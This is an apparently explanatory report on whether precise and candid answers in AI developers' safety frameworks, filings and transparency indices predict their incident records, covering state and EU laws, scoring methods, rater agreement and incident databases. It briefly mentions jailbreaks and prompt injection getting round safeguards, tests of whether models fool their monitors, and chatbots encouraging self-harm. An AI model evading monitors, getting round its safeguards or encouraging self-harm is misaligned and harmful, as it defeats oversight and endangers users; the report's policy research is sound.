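# Do precise answers to governance questions predict AI developers' safety records?

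## What developers are asked and where they answer

A governance question is any question about how a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models finds, limits and oversees risk. It may come from a law, an index, a survey or the developer's own pledge. Developers answer these questions in published safety policies, documents released with each model, surveys, reports to investors and filings with regulators. Raters give higher marks to specific and candid answers, and legislators have begun to require detail. Both assume that developers who write such answers also behave more safely. Few people have tested that assumption on AI developers, but researchers have tested versions of it for longer in securities filings, medicine, mining and chemicals.

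One common governance question is at what point a developer would stop a release. Suppose two imaginary developers, Aster and Birch, answer it. Aster writes, "We take safety seriously at every stage and will not release a model whose risks outweigh its benefits." Birch writes, "We will not release a model that breaks into more than 3 of our 20 test networks without human help. The head of security decides within ten days of the test. In March a model broke into 5, and we noticed only after release."

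Aster's sentence is boilerplate, wording so general that it would be true of almost any company. Birch's answer is specific because it names an actor, a threshold and a deadline, so an outsider could find it false. It is also candid, because Birch volunteers a failure that counts against it.

These answers are weaker evidence about future incidents, meaning events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, than they may seem. Birch evidently runs a test, but it has also released a model that exceeded its own limit, and three networks out of twenty may be a lax limit. Aster may have a stricter test that it keeps private, or no test at all. To predict which company will do more harm next year, a reader would want to know how answers like these have correlated with past incidents.

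### Where the answers appear

Birch's rule would normally appear in a safety framework, a developer's standing policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework, after the number more than doubled in 2025. Frameworks mostly describe the tests and protections a company intends to adopt as its models grow more capable. The result for any one model belongs in its model card or system card, a document released with the model that reports its tests, limits and safeguards.

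The Future of Life Institute, an outside nonprofit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, sends them a questionnaire that can cover matters no company has published. Companies can leave it blank.

In the United States, a company with listed shares, such as Alphabet or Microsoft, describes its material risks for investors in an annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K discourages companies from including risks that could apply to any company.

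Reports to regulators are mostly confidential and can be far more detailed than public documents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions about the models that developers use inside their own companies. These include what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, whether models generally run unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and whether the developer has tested if a model can consistently fool its monitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish high-level summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. If developers follow that advice, anyone who scores only the public documents will be scoring the vaguer answers.

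| Document | Main readers | Compulsory? | Cost of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, raters, officials | For large developers in California; in New York from January 2027 | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Model or system card | Users, researchers, journalists | The card itself, no; California requires much of its content | The same state penalties, for large developers |
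| Rater's survey | The rater, then readers of its grades | No | Reputation; state penalties if a large developer misstates catastrophic risk |
| Securities filing | Investors, the SEC | For companies with listed shares | SEC enforcement and investors' lawsuits |
| Report to a regulator | Officials | For developers above legal thresholds | State penalties as above; in the EU, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

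### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have heavier duties.

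A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework on ten topics, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Among them are:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the protections that apply at those thresholds
- the review before a release or extensive internal use
- the use of outside assessors
- the security of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs

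"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that gives one user dangerous medical advice would not meet this definition.

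The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, stating basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. Developers can include all of this in a system card. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months by default, and the public has no right to see them. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted versions for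 five years.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers more than the required documents, so on a plain reading it applies to a reply to a rater's survey. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which for a company at the $500 million threshold would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue per violation. The same penalty applies to a large developer that breaks its own framework. A prosecutor could hold Birch to its limit of three networks, but Aster's sentence contains almost nothing enforceable.

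The AI Act is binding law in the European Union. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary tool for complying with it, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. A provider that does not sign the code must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

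That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets some requirements that California does not. Signatories must divide each serious risk into tiers, justify where they draw the lines, and describe the protections each tier would require. They must also estimate when they expect a model to pass the highest tier they have reached so far, as a range of dates or a probability distribution. Anyone who has the forecast can later compare it with what happened. At least once a year after a model goes on the market, signatories must assess the framework, including any departures from it and the reasons for them. This measure does not oblige them to publish the assessment.

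California's documents are largely for the public, while European rules require developers to report mainly to the regulator, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Signatories to the Code of Practice give the Commission's AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and report the measures they have carried out for each model. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules, by requesting information or recalling models, on August 2, 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

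New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The rewritten text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's law almost clause by clause, with the same ten topics and the same revenue threshold. But New York requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires one that "describes" how the developer "approaches" it. The act does not define "in detail", but a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements.

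That office opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10, 2026, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Federal law could still override these state laws. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes a discussion draft in which the Great American AI Act would do so, and SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

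None of these laws specifies an answer to the question put to Aster and Birch. Each developer writes its own stopping point, and the regulator then holds the developer to it. The gap is wider for internal use, where Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies what information a developer should disclose.

### From the answer to the record

A developer's answer is connected to the entries in an incident database only if the answer reflects the developer's practice, the practice affects what harm occurs, and somebody records that harm. Any of these links can fail.

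Good answers are easy to write, so they may not reflect what a developer does. The evaluation nonprofit METR, for example, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the point of view of a hypothetical developer, drawing on the European Code and SB 53. Practice does sometimes change with policy. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out misuse in making biological weapons.

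A developer that follows its stated practices may still fail to prevent harm. Developers train their models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries succeed about half the time. Harm also depends on exposure, which is the amount of use, such as miles driven or conversations held, so a careful developer with a billion users may see more incidents than a careless one with a thousand.

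A developer's incident record consists of the incidents that someone detected, attributed to the developer and entered in a database or report. It always omits some incidents that occurred. The compulsory answers concern catastrophes that would kill dozens of people, but the incidents in a developer's record may be mostly smaller harms.

### Predicting, causing and making checkable

People who favour precise answers tend to run three claims together.

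The claim that precise answers predict safety holds if developers that write like Birch have fewer incidents per million conversations next year, even if the only reason is that well-staffed companies both write better documents and build safer models. The technical term is predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts an outcome measured later and independently.

*Precise answers cause safety.* A regulator might require Aster to put a number in its framework, and an engineer might then use that number to block a release that would otherwise have gone ahead.

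Precise answers let auditors check safety commitments. Birch promised a decision within ten days, so an auditor who sees no decision on day eleven has found a breach, whether or not anyone was harmed.

Charnock and colleagues make the causal claim that disclosure can encourage developers to adopt responsible practices and keep to them. Their evidence is indirect; they cite a finding that employees tend to work better when they expect an audit. They also argue for checkability, describing disclosures as a "verifiable record" against which outsiders can judge later claims. Neither argument shows that a reader can identify the safer developer from its documents today. Of the three claims, checkability needs the least evidence, but it is of little use unless somebody checks. StateScoop reports that in September 2026 California's governor ordered officials to speed up a system of independent safety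 audits.

### What a correlation is

Most tests of the predictive claim calculate the correlation between developers' specificity scores and their incident rates. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. The raters' assumption implies a negative correlation, meaning that developers with above-average scores tend to have below-average incident rates. A correlation of zero means there is no straight-line relation, and −1 means that every developer falls exactly on a downward line. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in incident rates that a straight-line relation with specificity scores accounts for, so a correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9%.

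One extreme case can distort an ordinary correlation. If four developers have between two and five incidents and another has 400, that developer largely determines the result. Rank correlation avoids this by using only the order. Suppose five developers, listed from most to least specific, come 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th for fewest incidents. The gaps between each developer's two positions are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the squares of those gaps add up to 4. Spearman's formula for n developers is

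1 − 6 × (sum of squared gaps) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The sign is positive because both lists run from best to worst.

A rank correlation of 0.8 is weaker support than it seems when it comes from only five developers. Five developers can be ranked in 120 orders, and 8 of those match the specificity list at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in fifteen. With twelve developers, the minimum that Bengio and colleagues counted, chance would still produce a rank correlation of about 0.5 or more roughly one time in twenty.

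## How specificity and candour are measured

To correlate developers' answers with their incidents, researchers must first turn the answers into numbers. They do this either by counting specific words or by reading documents and scoring them. Both methods measure specificity much better than candour.

### Counting names, dates and sums

Critics have long complained that Item 1A, the risk section that the SEC has required in annual reports since 2005, is boilerplate. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, devised a score that shows how far the complaint applies to any one company. Their software finds seven kinds of expression: names of people, places and organisations, sums of money, percentages, times and dates. The score is

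specific expressions ÷ total words in the section

Hope and colleagues illustrate the idea with two sentences that could describe the same company. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" has nine words, two of which are names ("China" and "Microsoft"), so it scores 2/9, or 0.22. "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" has ten words and no names, so it scores 0. Their main version drops filler words before dividing, which would raise the first score and leave the second at 0. Only the first sentence lets an investor know to watch China and Microsoft, since the second could appear in thousands of companies' reports.

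Across 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, the average score was 0.054, or about five specific expressions per hundred words. Companies added specific words over those years, as the SEC had asked, but they added general words faster.

To check that the software was measuring specificity as readers understand it, Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate 95 risk sections. The average rating rose steadily from the fifth of documents the software scored lowest to the fifth it scored highest. The individual ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores, so the scores accounted for only about a quarter (0.51² = 26%) of the variation in the ratings.

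Hope and colleagues then tested whether investors used the extra detail. They measured how far each company's share price moved, up or down, in the three days around the filing. The average movement was 4%, and it was 0.08 percentage points larger for a company one standard deviation above average for specificity. Sums of money and dates accounted for most of the effect. They also matched each company's 2006 score to its filings from 2001 to 2004, before Item 1A was compulsory, and found no effect. The score is therefore unlikely to just identify companies whose shares always moved sharply when they filed.

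They also found that specificity benefits analysts. Morgan Stanley's analysts publish optimistic, pessimistic and central valuations of each share. If the analysts understand a company's risks, the final price should be further from the central valuation when the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic ones is wider. In a sample of 627 company-years, this held for companies in the top fifth for specificity but not for those in the bottom fifth.

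So specific answers seem to give investors useful information. Hope and colleagues did not test whether companies that gave specific answers had fewer recalls, spills or injuries. They also assumed that companies can withhold details but cannot invent them. They found that companies with more volatile share prices wrote more specifically, while companies that spent heavily on research, and so had more secrets to protect, wrote less specifically. If AI developers follow the same pattern, many will write vaguely regardless of how safe they are.

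The software would also score a good safety framework inaccurately. Birch, the imaginary developer with a limit of 3 test networks out of 20, would get credit for mentioning March and perhaps for "ten days". It would get none for the limit, because plain counts are not among the seven categories, though "15%" would earn credit. "The head of security" would also earn nothing, because it is a job title, not a person's name. Birch could raise its score by mentioning its offices in London and Tokyo, even though this would not make its safety commitments more precise.

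### Marking commitments

A human reader can give credit for a threshold in any form. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one as promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The researchers work or have worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They drew up 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

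Each company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 means the company's framework does not mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject with important gaps, and 100% means it could hardly be better. One criterion is risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored 75% because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it aims to prevent in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

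Stelling and colleagues give lower marks for "may consider" than for "will", because a company that says it "may consider pausing" development can carry on without breaking its word. They do not deduct a fixed amount for such wording. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable", which they called heavily hedged. It still earned 50% on the criterion about halting development, level with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and ahead of the other eight companies.

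No company scored well overall. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a framework would get if it matched the best-scoring company on every criterion. A company could therefore score three times the median using only commitments that competitors have already made. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

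Companies scored lowest on the criteria where a number would have been most useful. None scored above 10% for stating a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for stating dangerous capabilities as quantities. Many referred to "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without saying how much uplift they meant. OpenAI came closest with its threshold for models that speed up AI research, which is an improvement as large as that from its o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

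Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, not model cards or what happens inside the companies. They acknowledge that they may therefore "underrate Providers with strong internal practices and sparse documentation" and overrate those "with detailed commitments and poor follow-through". They also marked whether a framework describes a process, "not whether those processes are well-designed". Amazon, for example, got the highest mark for security measures, 74%, for nearly three pages of description that named its encryption standards, though nobody at SaferAI tested the encryption.

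Developers also revise their frameworks faster than the scores are updated. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Ticking off disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far more than safety, and only a minority of its indicators are governance questions. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies that develop foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. Companies received one point for each of 100 indicators on which they disclosed enough. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, computing power and water. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

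The team invited 23 companies to write reports on themselves, and seven did. It compiled reports on six more from public documents. Two team members scored every indicator independently and settled their differences by discussion. Each company then saw its scores and could correct or add to its answers, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to other businesses, which may need more information than consumers do. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

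The mean fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the team, gives the fall as 58 to 40 "with this change in criteria in mind". Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. Many became harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its language model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

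The set of companies also changed. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and without them the 2025 mean would have been 49. The nine companies in both editions lost only about five or six points on average, and that figure still includes the effect of harder indicators. Changes among the nine varied widely. IBM gained 31 points, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37.

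Some companies did withdraw information. Between 2024 and 2025, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the amount of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. But a fall of 17 or 18 points is poor evidence that the industry as a whole became that much more secretive.

Scores also depend on the effort a company puts into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Part of the gap arises because companies can include unpublished facts in their own reports, and part probably because companies willing to write one are more open anyway. On six indicators that depend on material already public, such as open weights and terms of use, the companies that wrote reports still scored higher, at 4.6 points to 3.5. Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers for the first time, and IBM formatted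 almost every answer like the sample. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted participated, down from 74% the year before.

A yes-or-no indicator cannot show when an answer becomes less precise. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that it had trained a model on "768 NVIDIA A100s and 2048 TPUv4s" (two kinds of AI chip). In 2025 it reported using about 1,500 processors for a newer model, split roughly 60:40 between two suppliers. Wan and colleagues cite this as a less precise answer that did not change the score. Hope and colleagues' software might detect such a change because it counts expressions rather than giving a yes-or-no score.

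The December 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026), *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, is the journal version of that edition.

### Exact but useless, vague but honest

Suppose Birch raised its limit from 3 test networks to 19 out of 20. Its answer would be as specific as before, but hardly any model would fail the test. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, under their method, a company can score well for defining thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. A candid company would add that no model it has tested has come near the limit.

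Suppose that Aster, the imaginary developer that wrote only boilerplate, added "Our monitoring has missed serious misuse, and we do not know how much." This sentence contains no name, number or date, and an outsider would struggle to prove it false. It would score 0 on the word count and little or nothing on the SaferAI criteria. But it is a better reason to worry about Aster than a limit of 19 networks is to trust Birch.

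Real frameworks contain milder cases. Google DeepMind wrote that its capability levels for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, were "exploratory and intended for illustration only", so it attached no acceptance criteria to them. This admission is useful because a reader who saw only the levels might take them for working limits. Stelling and colleagues cite it as one reason for giving Google DeepMind 10% on risk tolerance. The score is fair, since their criterion is whether the company has set a tolerance, but a company that did not disclose the same gap would have scored no worse.

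Low candour is harder to see, because the evidence is usually a missing fact. One sign is the use of "could" for something that has already happened. Hope and colleagues reprint a 2007 filing by Williams Controls, a vehicle parts maker, as an example of high specificity. In one heading, the company warns that products "could be recalled", but it discloses only at the end of the paragraph below that it had such a recall in fiscal 2001.

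If Williams Controls had left out that last sentence, the warning would have misled investors, but its specificity score would hardly have changed, because the only specific detail in the admission is a date. An earlier sentence in the same paragraph scores at least as high because it names a 1966 safety law and the agency that enforces it, even though any American maker of truck parts could have written that sentence.

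Selective reporting is another sign, and it is common among AI developers. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested the risks before release and published the results at the same time. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, and three published evidence of how well the safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies do this because good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could be used against them in a lawsuit.

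Stock refusals are less clear evidence. Anthropic gave the same reply for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. Readers learn nothing about the subject from this reply, but they can see that information is missing. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals, such as the danger that attackers who knew its data sources could poison them.

Some of the index's indicators concern candour. Two cover whether a company discloses major security incidents and misuse incidents involving its model. A company can also earn a point by admitting that it does not know something, such as the energy used in training, if it names the supplier that does. But these make up only a handful of the 100 points, and IBM would still have come first without them.

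Candour is also harder to score in principle. Software can count dates without any information about the company, but a rater needs a list of past events to tell whether "could" conceals one. If a researcher marks a company down for concealing an incident and then counts the same incident against its safety record, the two measures will correlate by construction. To avoid this, the researcher would have to judge candour against one year's incidents and test the score on incidents from a later year, which none of the three instruments does.

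### How far raters agree

A score is of little use for prediction if another competent rater would have given a different one. On the transparency index, the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, up from about 85% in earlier editions. Some of this agreement is luck. Before the companies responded, they had earned about 31% of the points on average. Two people who awarded points at random at that rate would both say yes about 10% of the time and both say no about 48% of the time, so they would agree on about 57% of decisions. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

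(0.894 − 0.572) ÷ (1 − 0.572) = 0.75

The scorers achieved about three quarters of the possible agreement beyond what chance would produce, which is good for judgements of this kind.

But they were colleagues applying the same rules to the same material, and may have missed the same facts. For the six companies that wrote no report, Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent to search for information. On average, the agent found information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on 8. People still had to check the agent's results because some were irrelevant.

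Stelling and colleagues did not measure agreement this way. One researcher gave the first marks for three of the groups, and another did so for governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the marks, but it doesn't show how much the four would have disagreed if each had marked independently.

Different organisations disagree much more. Stelling and colleagues compared their results with those of AI Lab Watch, which also rates AI companies on safety. Both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and AI Lab Watch gave it 5%. The AI Safety Index, like AI Lab Watch, puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

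Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater counts. They credited only commitments in the companies' frameworks, while the other raters also credited model cards and safety research. Meta's framework was more explicit about how disasters might unfold and how the company would monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

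Even on the SaferAI criteria, Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is fragile. Each company's rounded marks for identifying, analysing and treating risks add up to 70. Meta is ahead only because it scored 15% on governance and Google DeepMind scored 12%. If the mark for treating risks had counted double, Google DeepMind would have scored higher overall.

Six companies appear in both the SaferAI and the transparency rankings, which allows a rough test of how well the two match.

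| Company | SaferAI score | Rank | Transparency score | Rank | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 1 | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 2 | 35 | 4 | 4 |
| Meta | 21 | 3 | 31 | 5 | 4 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 20 | 4 | 41 | 2 | 4 |
| Amazon | 18 | 5 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 16 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 0 |

The squared gaps between the two rankings add up to 16, so their Spearman correlation is 1 − 96/210, or 0.54. Chance alone would produce at least that much agreement about one time in seven. Both rankings put Anthropic first and xAI last, but they disagree on whether OpenAI or Amazon gives better answers.

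### How disagreement weakens a correlation

With so few developers, a change of rater can create or destroy a finding. In the earlier example, five developers listed from most to least specific came 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th for fewest incidents, a rank correlation of 0.8. Suppose a second rater keeps the same order but moves the second developer, which had the fewest incidents, to last place, much as AI Lab Watch marked Meta far lower than SaferAI did. The squared gaps now add up to 22 and the correlation falls to −0.1, so one disagreement has removed the strong support for the raters' assumption. This is an unlucky case, but one like it could easily occur with only five developers.

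In larger samples, random disagreement has a more predictable effect, which is to pull the correlation towards zero. Statisticians describe it in terms of reliability, the correlation that two equally good and independent measurements of the same thing would have with each other. A perfectly reliable measure has a reliability of 1, and pure noise has a reliability of 0. If the errors are random, then on average

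observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of incident rates)

If the true correlation between good answers and incident rates were −0.5, that would be a strong result. The 0.54 from the six companies above gives a rough guess at the reliability of the scores, but six companies are very few and the two instruments were not designed to measure quite the same thing. With that reliability, a study would find a correlation of about −0.37 even if the incident records were perfect, and about −0.27 if they were only as reliable as the scores.

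Detecting a weaker correlation requires a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 29 developers. For −0.37 the number is about 55, and for −0.27 it is over 100. SaferAI could find only 12 frameworks to score, so a study of AI developers that finds no correlation may have missed a real one.

Some disagreement between raters is systematic. A rater who gives credit for published safety research will tend to favour large companies, which can afford more of it. Large companies also tend to have more exposure, so they could have both higher marks and more incidents even if their answers were no better and their models no more dangerous. Averaging several raters' marks would reduce random errors but would not remove a bias that the raters share.

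## What incident records count and what they miss

Testing the raters' assumption also requires a measure of how much harm each developer's systems cause. The usual sources are three public databases, which together describe about 9,000 incidents. The number of entries for a developer depends on press coverage and editors' choices as well as on how much harm occurred.

### How an event becomes an entry

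Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a web form, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The system must also have contributed to the harm, so that the event would probably not have happened without it. The editors record allegations and do not investigate every claim themselves.

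These rules leave out many failures. A legal citation that an AI tool invents is an incident if a lawyer files it in court, but usually not if a colleague catches it in a draft. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice. A near miss is usually not recorded if the system's own safeguard prevented the harm.

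Each entry lists the developer, which built the system, separately from the deployer, which used it. Editors may name a developer only if a source does. If a law firm will not say which chatbot produced its fake citations, the entry does not count against any named developer.

Later articles, lawsuits and investigations go into the existing entry for the event. If the same system later causes a similar harm in a similar way, editors can file the new event as a "variant" of the old one. They can also treat a whole scam campaign as one incident, so there may be far fewer entries than victims.

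The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI (OECD, *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*). Anyone can submit an entry, and reviewers check submissions before publishing them (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*). Entries name developers and deployers, and they cover controversies as well as incidents, so the repository's scope is wider than that of incident-only databases. One entry concerns OpenAI's use of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, which other databases might not count as an incident. AIAAIC's definition covers only events that have become public.

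The third database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. People don't submit incidents to it. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. They also fill in details such as the country, the industry and who was affected. Researchers who want to count incidents by company may have to find the company names in the articles.

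To catch duplicates, the OECD's software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to a new one, and a language model checks whether any of them should be grouped with it. But the software collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. News of a lawsuit that a family files a year after a death could therefore be counted as a second incident.

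Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

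The same search in the AIID found only 12 entries for 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of these harms came from two entries that each covered many users. One of the two exists because OpenAI itself disclosed how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

The databases also overlap. For example, AIAAIC had supplied 4% of the AIID's incidents by May 2024. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three databases, screened the OECD's entries for actual harm and removed duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two.

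### Whose harms reach the databases

Journalists supply most of the material in all three databases, and most of those journalists write in English. When Agarwal and Nene counted the AIID's sources in 2024, The Guardian came first with 143 reports, and the next seven outlets were also American or British. In AIAAIC, 47% of incidents were in the United States, 6.5% in the United Kingdom and 5.9% in China. India, with about four times as many people as the United States, had 2.3%.

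A few people choose much of what enters the AIID. Seven submitters accounted for 70% of its incidents in May 2024, counting all anonymous submitters as one. The most active submitters are current or former editors of the database, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had made 84% of all submissions by 2026, and that most of them passed on articles they happened to read.

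Incident records are especially likely to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyzes 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that a child's gradual dependence on a chatbot seldom produces an event for a reporter to write about.

Prominent companies get more than their share of entries. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the SEC, except Alphabet. Those two companies run some of the world's most popular AI products, so greater exposure may explain part of their lead. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat counts from the AI Incident Database (AIID) as safety rates unless they can measure exposure and account for gaps in coverage. They add that a company's total can change without any new incident, because editors sometimes merge two names for the same company.

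Press attention also changes over time. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of all AI-related events in the news was stable. Some of the rise may therefore reflect more news about AI. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing that in aviation, news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017, while fatal accidents became less frequent.

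### The four factors in a count

A developer's record is the product of four numbers:

recorded incidents = exposure × harmful events per unit of use × chance of detection × chance of being recorded

The last factor is the chance that a database records a detected event. Only the second factor measures how safe the developer's systems are in use. Suppose two developers each handle 100 million sessions in a year.

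| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 million | 100 million |
| Harmful events per million sessions | 2 | 5 |
| Harmful events | 200 | 500 |
| Share detected and recorded | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 50 |

Developer B's systems cause harm 2.5 times as often as Developer A's, but A's harmful events are five times as likely as B's to reach a database. A therefore has twice as many entries (5 ÷ 2.5 = 2), even though it is safer. Dividing by use does not solve the problem, because A still has one recorded incident per million sessions and B has 0.5. The records would rank the two developers correctly only if A's harmful events were less than 2.5 times as likely as B's to be recorded.

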